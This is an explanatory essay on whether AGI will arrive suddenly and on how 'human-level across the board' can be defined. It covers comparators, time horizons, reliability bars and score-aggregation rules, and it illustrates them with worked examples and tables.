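# Will AGI arrive suddenly? The "oh shit" moment and the definition of human-level performance across the board

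## The claim of a sudden arrival, and the terms it uses

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches humans across a wide range of tasks, rather than at one thing, such as playing chess. There is no agreed definition of exactly how capable it must be. The leading AI companies name AGI as their goal. *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (Musser, 2026) reports that in September 2026 OpenAI said AGI may have arrived or be imminent with its new model, Astra. Most of the public argument about AGI is about when it will arrive. People also argue about whether it will arrive all at once, so that everybody knows it, or so gradually that nobody can say afterwards when it happened.

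On the sudden view, AGI will come as an "oh shit" moment, in which a great many people realise within perhaps days or weeks that machines now match humans at nearly everything. The phrase is slang, and nobody seems to have coined it for AGI in particular. Programmers use it for a more private experience. In June 2026, andrehacker, a user of the discussion site Hacker News, asked readers in *Ask HN* to describe their "oh shit" moment with generative AI (systems that produce text, images or computer code), meaning the point at which they stopped dismissing the technology and felt slightly panicked by it. andrehacker assumed that people had this moment at different times and over different products. The claim about AGI is much stronger, because it requires many people to have the shock at roughly the same time. The phrase is a useful label, but its popularity is not evidence for the claim.

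Public shock also doesn't require anything close to AGI. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* reports that the media called ChatGPT's rise "shocking" and "breathtaking", but few people at the time thought it could do nearly everything a person can.

### Where the term AGI comes from, and its rivals

The earliest known use of the term "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) is in a paper on military strategy, *Nanotechnology and International Security* (Gubrud, 1997). Gubrud warned that AGI, together with machines able to build objects molecule by molecule, could upset the balance between armed states. He expected that actual and perceived power balances "would shift dramatically and abruptly", mostly because of self-replicating factories and much less because of AGI.

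The term spread through a book on powerful, broadly capable AI that the AI researcher Ben Goertzel was editing with Cassio Pennachin in about 2002. Their working title was "Real AI", which Goertzel thought too controversial, and Shane Legg, who later co-founded the laboratory DeepMind, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence" instead. In *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, Goertzel recalls that he did not love the phrase but liked the alternatives less, and that he heard of Gubrud's paper only some years later. The word "general" echoes the "g factor", the general intelligence that IQ tests are supposed to measure. Goertzel concedes that the word is awkward, because no real system will ever be totally general.

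Goertzel's early definition of AGI, which the writer Jasmine Sun quotes in *agi (disambiguation)*, contains no comparison with people. It requires a reasonable degree of self-understanding and self-control, and the ability to solve varied problems in varied contexts and to learn to solve problems that were unknown to the system at its creation. Goertzel told Musser that the human level "is an arbitrary point". Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google goes further and treats generality and ability as separate dimensions. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models (systems that learn from text to predict the next word) were general but not very good. By that standard, AGI arrived several years ago, but not on any single day. A claim about the moment when machines match humans therefore needs a standard of human performance, which the term "AGI" does not supply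 by itself.

High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) does supply one. In the surveys of AI researchers that Katja Grace and her colleagues at the research group AI Impacts run, HLMI means unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, which is more than most definitions of AGI require. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, as Sun notes, uses the same initials for a lower bar: the AI need only match an ordinary person's work in the majority of occupations. Transformative AI, by contrast, drops the comparison with humans altogether. Holden Karnofsky of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy has argued for it as the target that matters most. The term covers any AI that brings about a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution, even if the AI lacks many human abilities. A system that was a superb chemist and engineer and hopeless at everything else might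 qualify. Conversely, a machine could match people at every task and transform nothing for some years, if it cost too much to run. (HLMI excludes that case, because of the words "more cheaply".)

The choice of target affects what "sudden" could mean. A machine can be tested for AGI or HLMI at a particular time, at least in principle. Whether an AI was transformative also depends on what the rest of the world did with it, which may only be clear in hindsight. An agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft used an even more economic definition. According to a press report that Sun cites, it tied AGI to systems that can bring in $100 billion of profit, so the date of AGI's arrival would depend partly on sales.

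### Four events under one description

The popular picture of a sudden arrival treats at least four events as one, though they need not happen together. Capability may jump, meaning that some measured ability rises far above its earlier trend. Steadily improving capability may cross a threshold, such as the performance of an average professional. People may recognise that machines have crossed it. The economy may change as firms hand work over to machines.

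An invented example shows how a jump in ability, human-level performance, public recognition and job losses can happen separately. Suppose that an AI system audits company accounts, that examiners mark its work out of 100, and that the average human auditor scores 80. The system gains five points every year, and one year it passes the human average by going from 78 to 83, without any jump. If nobody reads the examiners' results and the law still requires a human signature, nobody notices and no auditor loses work. Three years later, a newspaper stages a contest between the system and a leading accountancy firm, and the whole country learns that the system is better than the average auditor. Public recognition is the only new development that year. A different system jumps from 30 to 60 in a single year, but it is still a bad auditor and nobody hires it. A third system improves only from 65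 to 70 but costs almost nothing. Firms may accept its mistakes and dismiss half their auditors, although everyone knows that it is worse than the people it replaced.

Strictly, the claim of an "oh shit" moment is about recognition. The jump, the crossing and the economic change are possible causes of that recognition, but people often use evidence for one of the four as evidence for another. A steep rise in test scores, for instance, does not by itself show that the public will have a moment of realisation, and machines could reach the human level without causing mass unemployment.

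The note *step changes from steady progress*, published on a personal website, gives a historical illustration. Engines improved by roughly 20 per cent a decade for two centuries. For the first 120 years this made no difference to horses, and then 90 per cent of them vanished within a generation. The note offers little support for these figures, so they are best read as a sketch. Still, they describe an economic change that was abrupt compared with what came before, without any jump in the engines. That change took a generation, which is much longer than the word "moment" suggests.

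*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review from the research organisation RAND, draws a similar distinction. Language models largely drafted its text, and people then checked it. The review separates the demonstration of a capability from its deployment and from the transformation of society, and holds that the three may run on different timelines. However, it does not treat recognition as a separate event, and the sudden view is chiefly about recognition.

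The idea that AGI is all-or-nothing causes further confusion because it can mean two different things. In the online discussion of a post titled *AGI is Here*, one participant suggests that an AGI must beat half of human participants on every task that testers can define, and concludes that AGI is therefore "a binary thing". This is true in the sense that a system either meets that standard or doesn't. But a system could reach the standard through gradual improvement, and people may not notice for months, just as a family may not notice when a child first becomes taller than her mother. *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment*, an essay on an AI-safety forum, claims instead that general intelligence is itself a binary property, "with nothing in-between", and that a system's capabilities "will skyrocket" once it has the property. That is a hypothesis about how minds work, and defining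 AGI by a pass mark provides no evidence for it.

### What forecasters do

In this debate, a forecaster is anyone who puts numbers on future events such as the arrival of AGI. Some are AI researchers answering a survey, and others are superforecasters, people with an unusually good record in forecasting tournaments. Forecasters usually give probabilities by date. For example, one might give AGI a 10 per cent chance of arriving by 2032 and a 50 per cent chance by 2045. The year at which the probability reaches 50 per cent is that person's median. A group's median is usually the middle answer when all the answers are put in order. When Sarma and colleagues report a median of 2047 for HLMI from a large survey of AI researchers, they mean that the researchers, taken together, thought it as likely to come before that year as after it (or never).

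A forecast can be judged right or wrong only if it has resolution criteria, the written rules that decide whether and when the event has happened. These rules can be surprisingly indirect. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* discusses a forecasting tournament in which one question depended on whether Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists. The superforecasters' median forecast was 1 per cent by 2030 and 20.5 per cent by 2050. That question measures when one philosopher recognises AGI, which could be years after machines have met his standard, or before they have. A question based on a test score measures when machines reach a set level, and it could resolve without anybody outside the field hearing of it.

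Many questions of the latter kind rely on benchmarks. A benchmark is a set of tasks with a marking scheme that developers can use to compare AI systems with one another and often with people. The systems of most interest are frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Sarma and colleagues note that between 17 November and 11 December 2025, four laboratories released major new models, and each briefly took the top position on capability benchmarks before the next overtook it. They add that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, meaning that the best models score so near the maximum that the test no longer separates them. Researchers then write a harder test. A model can therefore pass a threshold that seemed momentous when researchers set it, and the result may be only one of several that month.

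These forecasts don't directly measure how suddenly AGI will arrive. Two people may both give 2047 as their median, even though one expects a breakthrough around then to change everything overnight and the other expects gradual progress to reach the threshold for AGI that year. A wide range of possible dates doesn't imply a gradual arrival either, just as a geologist can be confident that a volcano will erupt violently without knowing in which decade.

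No major survey appears to have asked forecasters whether AGI's arrival will feel sudden. The closest topic is the long dispute about takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level to far beyond it. Sarma and colleagues list the speed of capability gain among the main points on which forecasters disagree. But a forecast of that speed doesn't tell us what the public would notice, or when. So no poll supports the claim that forecasters as a group expect a sudden moment, or the claim that they expect a gradual one.

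Swings in predicted dates don't show that AGI will arrive suddenly, because people can revise their expectations sharply several times without AGI ever arriving suddenly. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Wiblin (2026) describes how he set out to explain why people's timelines were getting longer, only for the mood to reverse as he was finishing the research. This is some evidence that informed opinion can turn within months.

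The remaining evidence is the opinions of individuals, who disagree. Sun expects that some company will declare it has reached AGI and people will argue online about whether it counts, while the world outside looks "basically the same as the day before". According to a summary of the podcast episode *Moonshots EP 201* (2025), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that AGI will come "whooshing by" and prove more continuous than people had thought, though the quotation is second-hand and lacks its context. By contrast, the forum text *Do any humans have the general-intelligence property?* argues that nothing would make an AI's progress stall at the human level, and that developers who meant to stop there would probably overshoot and go straight to something "impossible-to-ignore".

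Those who expect AGI to arrive suddenly think that a jump in capability, or the loss of the last important human advantage, will make the change so obvious that most people recognise it at about the same time. Others expect a gradual arrival, in which machines meet different standards of human performance in different years and people are still arguing over the date after most of the change has happened.

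## What "human-level" compares a machine with

Calling a machine "human-level" means little without specifying the comparator (the person or group it is measured against), the time and tools each side gets, the cost, and the reliability (how often the machine has to succeed). For example, a machine that drafts contracts may do better than an ordinary adult but worse than a mid-ranking lawyer. It may beat that lawyer when she has twenty minutes, but lose to her when she has a week and a library of old contracts to copy from. Its drafts may cost pennies, or more than her fee. It may equal her on most contracts but ruin one in ten.

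These choices can decide whether a system counts as AGI before anyone tests it. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) checked the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks against several types of definition. The claim held only under definitions based on task performance. It failed under definitions based on a profile of mental abilities or on how efficiently a system learns, and it could not be judged under an economic definition without evidence that machines were replacing workers. Because Aguilera Briones chose the definitions and did the scoring alone, using sources from 2024 and 2025, the exercise shows that a verdict can depend on the definition, but not how often it does.

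### Which humans

Shane Legg, who suggested the name AGI to Goertzel, described AGI as a machine that can do the cognitive tasks that people can typically do. He has called a machine at this level "minimal AGI", to distinguish it from one that matches the most exceptional people. The word "typically" limits which tasks count as well as how well the machine must do them. A typical adult can plan a journey or follow the plot of a film but has never drafted a merger agreement, so on a strict reading, a machine could be a minimal AGI and know nothing about contracts.

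*Position: Levels of AGI* (2023), by Morris, Sohl-Dickstein, Legg and others at Google DeepMind, replaced the single threshold with a series of levels. It rates a system on performance, or how well it does a task compared with people, and on generality, or the range of tasks on which it performs that well. There are five levels of performance above the lowest level, which is for ordinary software without AI.

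| Level | Performance | A narrow system at this level |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to an unskilled person, or somewhat better | Simple rule-based programs |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Voice assistants such as Siri |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | The grammar checker Grammarly |
| 4. Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | The chess computer Deep Blue |
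| 5. Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins |

From level 2 upwards, the people a machine is compared with depend on the task. For writing English, only people who are literate and fluent in English count, and for drafting contracts, presumably only people who draft contracts do. A general system earns a level by reaching it on most cognitive tasks, including learning new skills, while physical tasks are optional. In September 2023, Morris and colleagues put ChatGPT and its rivals at level 1, because they were Competent at short essays and simple code but not at most other things. They didn't say which tasks to include or what share of them a system must pass, though they expected the share to be very high but slightly below 100 per cent.

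Much of the disagreement about whether AGI has arrived comes from people placing it at different levels of the ladder. Agüera y Arcas's view that early language models already qualified fits level 1, Legg's definition fits level 2, and the definition in OpenAI's charter, systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, fits level 4. Two people can therefore agree about everything a system can do and still disagree about whether it is AGI.

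Even the people who propose a comparator can find it hard to apply consistently. Morris and colleagues rate the image generator DALL-E 2 as Expert because its pictures are better than most people can draw. But their own rule requires a comparison with people who can draw, and drawing better than most people is a much lower bar than reaching the 90th percentile of illustrators. Their ladder also grades performance much more finely than generality, which has only two categories, narrow and general. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) gives generality its own levels.

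### Time, tools and cost

Richard Ngo, who writes about AI safety, proposed fixing how much time the human experts get. *Clarifying and predicting AGI* (2023) defines a "t-AGI" as a system that beats most human experts on most cognitive tasks when the experts are given time t per task. A 1-second AGI has to recognise objects and answer trivia questions. A 1-hour AGI has to sit exams, write short articles and give legal opinions, and a 1-month AGI has to found a start-up or make a new scientific discovery. A 1-year AGI would need to beat people at practically everything, because even longer projects mostly break down into parts that one person can finish within a year. At the time, Ngo thought that existing systems were 1-second AGIs, close to 1-minute AGIs, and a couple of years short of 1-hour AGIs.

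The time limit applies only to the human, though in practice the machine is usually faster. Ngo compares machines with experts rather than laypeople because most people have so little experience of most tasks that we learn very little from a machine beating "most humans" at chess or coding. He doubts that the exact choice of expert matters much.

One reader objected that time isn't the right measure of difficulty. The physicist Ed Witten can give one-second answers about string theory that no AI of 2023 could have given, but those answers draw on decades of thought. The same reader described a month spent working out the principles of an unusual laser sensor, and argued that a month of building new concepts is far harder for a language model than a month of following a very long story. Ngo replied that questions from an expert's own private research are an unfair test, and that the sensor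 work is a one-month task. He granted that machines won't master all one-month tasks at once, but expected the dates to be closer together than people would otherwise guess. This prediction doesn't follow from the definition of t-AGI. If it is wrong, t-AGI will have no clear date for any long t, because a system will beat experts at some month-long tasks years before it beats them at others.

Tools raise a different difficulty because they can change the level of human performance a machine has to match. Morris and colleagues leave open whether the humans in a test may use tools, including AI tools, and suggest that it depends on the task. In their example, people now drive with automatic safety aids, so comparing a self-driving car with an unaided driver would do little to show whether the car is safe enough. By the same reasoning, a lawyer might be allowed to draft with the help of the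 system under test. If she corrects its mistakes, she will nearly always do at least as well as the system alone, however good it becomes. A comparison with assisted humans may therefore never produce a date for human-level AI, at least until human corrections stop improving the results.

The definitions differ sharply on cost. Ngo sets it aside because he expects any system that can do a task to need only a negligible share of the world's computing power to do it. The definition of HLMI includes cost, so a machine that drafts as well as a good lawyer but costs ten times as much could count towards level 3 of the ladder without meeting the standard for HLMI.

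### How often the machine must succeed

The research organisation METR also measures AI systems in human time, but it specifies the model's success rate. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a given success rate, where length is the time a skilled person needs. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and runs the model on the same tasks. Models usually succeed less often on longer tasks, so METR fits a falling curve to the results and finds the task length at which it crosses 50 or 80 per cent.

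A model's time horizon depends heavily on whether the required success rate is 50 or 80 per cent. On METR's original set of tasks, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50 per cent and 27 minutes at 80 per cent. A headline could fairly use either figure to describe how much skilled work the model can do.

The shape of the curve shows how quickly the horizon shrinks as the bar rises. METR's curve is logistic in the logarithm of task length, so the chance of success on a task of length t is

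p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where h is the 50 per cent horizon and β sets how steeply success falls. The two figures for Claude Opus 4.5 give a β of about 0.58. The model would then succeed on about 71 per cent of one-hour tasks and 43 per cent of eight-hour tasks, which is a gentle decline. But because the decline is so gentle, a success rate of 95 per cent would require tasks of about two minutes. That last number stretches the curve beyond the rates that METR usually reports, so it is only a rough guide. It does show why a model can seem astonishing to someone who can throw away its failures and unusable to someone who can't.

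In its May 2026 update, METR estimated that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had a time horizon of at least 16 hours at a 50 per cent success rate, but warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. A long time horizon doesn't make a model a t-AGI, because METR tests whether the model completes tasks, mostly in one field, whereas Ngo's definition requires it to beat most experts across most fields.

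### One system, three verdicts

This invented example combines the comparator with the reliability bar. Suppose a system drafts 100 commercial contracts and a panel of senior lawyers marks each draft out of 100 without knowing who wrote it. The panel usually gives 20 to a median adult, 70 to a typical commercial lawyer, and 90 to the best specialist in the country. The table shows how many of the system's drafts reach each mark, and whether the system passes if it must reach that mark half the time or nine times in ten.

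| Comparator | Drafts that reach the comparator's usual mark | Bar of 50 in 100 | Bar of 90 in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median adult (20) | 98 | Pass | Pass |
| Typical commercial lawyer (70) | 75 | Pass | Fail |
| Best specialist (90) | 30 | Fail | Fail |

Judged on the same hundred drafts, the system is human-level on both bars, on the looser bar only, or on neither, depending on the row. None of these verdicts is wrong. A person who would otherwise write her own tenancy agreement cares about the first row, and a law firm deciding whom to hire cares about the second.

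The stricter bar is also unfair to the system, because the typical lawyer would fail it too. If 70 is her median mark, she scores below 70 on about half of her contracts, and the bar allows that on only one in ten. This may be a sensible condition for buying the system, but it is a higher standard than human-level. A fairer test would count serious errors by both. If the lawyer writes an unenforceable clause in 3 contracts out of 100 and the system does so in 10, the system is less reliable than she is, whatever its average mark.

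Now suppose the system improves steadily. It will pass the remaining bars in different years, which will be further apart the more widely people's abilities vary and the more slowly the system improves. If it gains 20 marks a year, it goes from the level of a typical lawyer to that of the best specialist in about a year, and Ngo is right that the exact choice of expert hardly matters. If it gains two marks a year, that takes a decade, during which the public could disagree about whether the system had reached human level.

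### A human who doesn't exist

The best contract lawyer in the country is unlikely to also be its best cancer doctor, so a machine that has to match the best specialist in every field has to match a composite of many people. No actual person would pass that test. Ngo distinguishes this standard from a lower one. When he predicted that AI would beat "any human" at writing plans across many domains, he meant that no individual would do as well over the whole range, although the best specialist might still win in each domain. Suppose a lawyer scores 95 in law and 10 in medicine, a doctor has the opposite scores, and a machine scores 80 in both. The machine averages 80, compared with 52.5 for each human, but it is still worse than the better human in each field.

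A lower percentile still compares the machine with a composite of many people. Level 2 of the ladder, Competent, requires a machine to match the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks, and each task has its own group of skilled adults. Nobody is as good as the median translator, the median tax accountant, the median chess player and their counterparts in most other tasks. Although the names of the levels sound like descriptions of people, no individual human reaches Competent or any level above it.

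A composite bar, which combines the skills of many people, suits questions about the full automation of labour. People go to a lawyer for a contract and a doctor for a diagnosis, so a machine that is to replace all such specialists must match each of them at their own job. But the bar is a poor test of whether a machine is intelligent in the way that a person is.

Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks made that second point the centre of a February 2026 comment in *Nature*, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence? The evidence is clear*. According to Johnson, who described the comment for the University of California, they argue that general intelligence does not require perfection or mastery of every task, since no individual human has either. They also say it does not require a human-like brain, a body or superhuman ability. They sort the evidence into three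 tiers of increasing difficulty. The lowest is adequate conversation. Another group at their university found that people judged GPT-4.5 to be human 73 per cent of the time in a Turing test, a text conversation in which a judge tries to tell machine from human. The expert tier includes gold-medal performance at olympiads and PhD-level problem-solving in several fields. The superhuman tier requires revolutionary discoveries, which very few people ever make. The four argue that leading language models have met the first two tiers, and that this is more than we ask of one another.

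The argument against the composite bar is sound, because if general intelligence required being able to do everything, nobody would have it. But the argument applies only to abilities that many people also lack. It doesn't justify overlooking failures at things that nearly every adult can do, even when the model has won Olympiad medals. Morris and colleagues treat such failures as proof that a system is not an AGI at a given level.

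Several critics noticed that the standard of comparison changes. In *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a discussion on the philosophy website Daily Nous, Daniel Story pointed out that the comment first defines general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do. It later dismisses the demand for a body as a bias in favour of humans, although its own definition compares machines with humans. The blog post *Turing cycles* (2026) criticises a similar slip, from "general intelligence" to "AGI". The difference matters because a ten-year-old has general intelligence, but nobody would call a machine with a ten-year-old's abilities the AGI that the laboratories are trying to build.

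Other critics think that good answers are the wrong evidence. The philosopher Tim Maudlin objected in the Daily Nous discussion that a large enough look-up table, storing an answer to every possible question, could pass any typed test without being intelligent. *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought* (Salvaggio, 2026) traces the comment's claim to functionalism, a theory that identifies a mind by what it does rather than what it is made of. The look-up table is a serious objection to the word "intelligence", but it has much less force against the claim that machines perform at a human level, since a table that drafted excellent contracts would put lawyers out of work as surely as a thinking machine would.

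Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, stress reliability, which does bear on performance. A model trained on material that closely resembles a test may do well on the test and badly on slightly different work. They also cite a study in which language models and people rated the reliability of news sources. Their ratings often matched, but people held back when the evidence was thin, while the models tended to stay confident. A test that marks only the final rating would miss that difference, which could matter a great deal in a job where a confident mistake does serious harm.

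Their economic evidence is weaker. They cite an estimate that AI will raise productivity by no more than 0.66 per cent over ten years, and a finding that only a minority of firms report meaningful returns from it. Both are from 2025 and depend on how firms use AI as well as on what it can do.

A last criticism is that machines shouldn't be compared with individuals at all. The University of Western Australia's *Why comparisons between AI and human intelligence miss the point* argues that human intelligence is social and collective, so a machine that outscores one person in an exam has not surpassed it. A group is a harder standard to meet, but it can still be defined precisely. Ngo defines a (t,n)-AGI as a system that beats any group of n people working together on a task for time t. He thinks of superintelligence as a system that would beat all eight billion people working together for a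 year.

### Whether "human-level" has any fixed reference

Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, makes the more radical objection that "human-level" cannot define anything, because people differ in ability, education and access to tools, and there is no agreed list of tasks on which to compare them. Majumdar adds that humans are not general in any formal sense, because they do well on tasks their surroundings prepared them for and fail at others, such as long sums. He therefore counts a system as an AGI only relative to a family of tasks, how often each task comes up, a way of scoring, and a budget of time, computing power, tools and other resources.

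This is a convincing reason to ask for the missing information, and Majumdar himself says that unqualified claims about AGI are undefined rather than false. But even though people differ, someone can still choose a definite standard for comparison, such as "the median of 200 commercial lawyers, each with a day and the firm's usual software".

Majumdar goes further and claims that even a fully specified verdict is fragile. One of his conditions for AGI, breadth, is that the system must succeed on at least a share 1 − δ of tasks, where δ is the allowed share of failures. He argues that if the system fails at even one task, an "arbitrarily small" change in the mix of tasks can make it lose its AGI status. He proves this by mixing a share η of the failed task into the test, which makes the system fail at least that share of the time.

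The proof doesn't support "arbitrarily small", because it works only when η, the share of the test that changes, is larger than δ, the share of tasks the definition allows a system to fail. If the definition tolerates failure on 5 per cent of tasks, the proof needs a change to more than 5 per cent of the test. The exact condition depends on f, the share of tasks the system already fails. Swapping a share s of the tasks it passes for tasks it fails raises its failures to f + s, so the verdict changes only if s is greater than δ − f. With a tolerance of 5 per cent, a system that fails 1 per cent of tasks keeps its status until more than 4 per cent of the test changes for the worse, while a system that fails 4.9 per cent loses it once the change passes 0.1 per cent.

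So small differences in the task list can change the verdict only when a system is close to the bar, and a system that improves steadily has to pass through that region. In the weeks or months around the crossing, two careful testers with slightly different lists could reach opposite verdicts about the same machine. They would agree again once it was well past the bar.

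## What "across the board" requires when abilities are uneven

The contract example involved one kind of task, but human-level performance across the board involves thousands, and current AI systems are far better at some than at others. A model may win a gold medal at a mathematics olympiad and still start its next conversation with no memory of what its user told it an hour earlier. Researchers call this unevenness "jaggedness".

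*A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) describes AI whose areas of high competence are interspersed with areas of high error. The "jagged" metaphor comes from a field experiment with management consultants, in which AI improved their work on some realistic tasks and worsened it on others that looked similar. An AI model can be very good on average and still be hard to use, because people can't easily tell which tasks are safe to give it.

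*Cognitive Dark Matter* (Mineault and Griffiths, 2026) traces this unevenness to the training data. Models learn from what people have written and done, and these records contain little about some of the mental processes that produced them. Models learn an ability badly when it leaves few traces in the data. Building bigger models may not be enough to fix this. *LLM Jaggedness Unlocks Scientific Creativity* (2026) cites findings that larger models do worse on certain benchmarks and that more steps of reasoning can lower accuracy.

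If the unevenness persists, the first AGI won't resemble an average person. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) points out that current models are already superhuman in many respects, so a system that reaches the human level in general will be far above it on many tasks. Before then, whether a system counts as human-level depends on how evaluators combine its good and bad results into one verdict. Majumdar calls "human-level" undefined partly because there is no agreed way to do this.

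### Four ways to combine the scores

Suppose testers score ten abilities from 0 to 100, where 100 is the human level. System A scores 100 on nine abilities and 10 on the tenth, while System B scores 80 on all ten.

| Rule | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Average (arithmetic mean) | 91 | 80 |
| Share of abilities at 75 or more | 90% | 100% |
| Share of abilities at 90 or more | 90% | 0% |
| Geometric mean | 79 | 80 |
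| Harmonic mean | 53 | 80 |
| Minimum | 10 | 80 |

An average lets strong abilities make up for weak ones. *From AGI to ASI* takes inspiration from one such average, the Legg-Hutter score, which covers a system's performance on every task a computer could in principle set and gives simpler tasks more weight.

Using the minimum is the opposite extreme, because only the worst ability counts. *The Geometry of Benchmarks* (Chojecki, 2025) proposes a scale of this type. A system reaches a level only if it clears that level's threshold in every family of tasks, such as reasoning, memory and tool use. Its score in each family is its worst score on any set of tests in that family.

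A third rule counts the tasks on which a system passes. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) includes an example by Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, who listed ten very different tasks and said that success on at least eight would be strong evidence of generality. In *Do we already have AGI?*, Todd discusses a similar rule, under which AGI arrives when employers would rather hire an AI than a person for almost any job. Todd thinks this has clearly not happened. Counting passes is easy to understand, but it doesn't measure how badly a system fails the other tasks. The result can also depend heavily on the pass mark, as with System B, which passes every task if the mark is 75 but none if it is 90.

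The geometric and harmonic means lie between the average and the minimum. The geometric mean is the tenth root of the product of the ten scores, which for System A is 100 × 0.1^(1/10), or about 79. The harmonic mean is ten divided by the sum of the scores' reciprocals, which for System A is 10 / (9/100 + 1/10), or about 53. Both equal the average when all the scores are the same and fall further below it as the scores become more uneven.

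System A is therefore well ahead of System B, about level with it, or far behind it, depending on the rule. If no score can exceed 100 and AGI requires an overall score of 100, the choice of rule doesn't affect which systems qualify, because the average, the other means and the minimum all reach 100 only when every ability does. The choice matters when the bar is lower, and when judging how close a system is to AGI. With a bar of 90, System A would already be an AGI by its average, even though it fails almost completely at one ability.

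This agreement depends on capping each score at 100. Without the cap, a score of 190 for superhuman arithmetic would offset a 10 for memory, and a system could average 100 despite a severe deficit.

### Ten domains and a score of 57 per cent

In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) try to replace vague descriptions of human-level AI with a numerical score. They define AGI as AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". The large group behind the definition includes Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, and Gary Marcus, a prominent sceptic.

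Hendrycks and colleagues adapted their list of abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human intelligence that psychologists built from more than a century of test results. Psychologists look for groups of tests on which people's scores rise and fall together, and treat each group as evidence of one broad ability. Most major intelligence tests now follow the theory. The adapted list has ten domains worth 10 points each, each split into narrower abilities. On-the-spot reasoning, for example, has 4 points for induction, 2 each for deduction and for working out what other people believe, and 1 each for planning and adapting to feedback. People score models using the best tests available at the time, so two careful scorers could give the same model different totals.

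| Domain (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

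The zeros for storage are the most serious weakness. Questions in that domain include recalling the plot of a film the user showed the model last weekend, or formatting a balance sheet to a standard discussed earlier in the week. Most office workers could do this easily, but neither model stored new experiences in a lasting way. Users can partly work around the problem by putting old documents into the context window, the text a model can take into account at one time. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions". They argue that long contexts are expensive and inadequate for work that needs days or weeks of accumulated experience, and that people who mistake a workaround for the real ability may misjudge when AGI will arrive.

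A straight line through the two totals would reach 100 in early 2029, but there is little reason to trust that projection. Ten of the 30 points that GPT-5 gained are for sight and hearing, where GPT-4 scored zero because, according to the group, it could not process images or sound. Later models can't repeat the gain from acquiring these senses. Scores for storage, retrieval and speed did not improve.

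The 57 per cent is also out of date. In August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues' website for the definition still showed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, and nobody seems to have published scores for 2026 models. In the original paper, the group thought a score of 100 was unlikely within a year. That year has passed, with no published score to check the prediction against.

Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that weighting the domains equally in the total score is one choice among many, and that their examples assume English. A system that scored 90 per cent overall but zero for memory storage would be badly impaired, so they recommend publishing the score for each domain along with the total. They also say that they are not combining the talents of many people, but many well-educated adults would fall short of a full score, which requires mastery of all ten domains, including calculus, mental rotation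 and musical rhythm.

### The objection to averaging

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, argues that the total should reflect such impairments in the first place. In people, reasoning depends on working memory, and learning depends on memories that last. A system with a severe weakness in one of these may be unable to use its strengths elsewhere, yet averaging treats the ten domains as if a surplus in one could pay for a deficit in another. Fourati replaces the average with a family of means that includes it:

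M(p) = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + sₙ^p) / n)^(1/p)

Here s₁ to sₙ are the scores in the n domains, and p controls how far strengths can offset weaknesses. Setting p to 1 gives the average, and setting it to −1 gives the harmonic mean. M(p) approaches the geometric mean as p approaches 0, and the lowest score as p approaches −∞.

Fourati considers the minimum too crude, because it changes only when the worst domain improves, and the harmonic mean can collapse to almost nothing when a profile is uneven. The proposed coherence score therefore doesn't commit to any one value of p. It averages M(p) over the whole range from −1 to 1:

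coherence score = ½ ∫ M(p) dp, from p = −1 to p = 1.

System A, with its nine perfect scores and one 10, would get about 77. The real models fare much worse.

| Measure | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Average (p = 1) | 27 | 58 |
| p = 0.5 | 16 | 50 |
| Geometric mean (p = 0) | 0 | 16 |
| Harmonic mean (p = −1) | 0 | 0 |
| Coherence score | 7 | 24 |

(Fourati starts from an average of 58 for GPT-5, one point above the total in the table of domains.)

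The recomputed scores are less solid than the objection behind them. A geometric mean is zero whenever any score is zero, and GPT-5 has a zero for memory storage. It gets 16 only because Fourati replaces each zero with one millionth of full marks. A floor of 1 per cent would be hardly more arbitrary, and the published domain scores would then give a geometric mean of about 39. The coherence score is partly arbitrary for the same reason.

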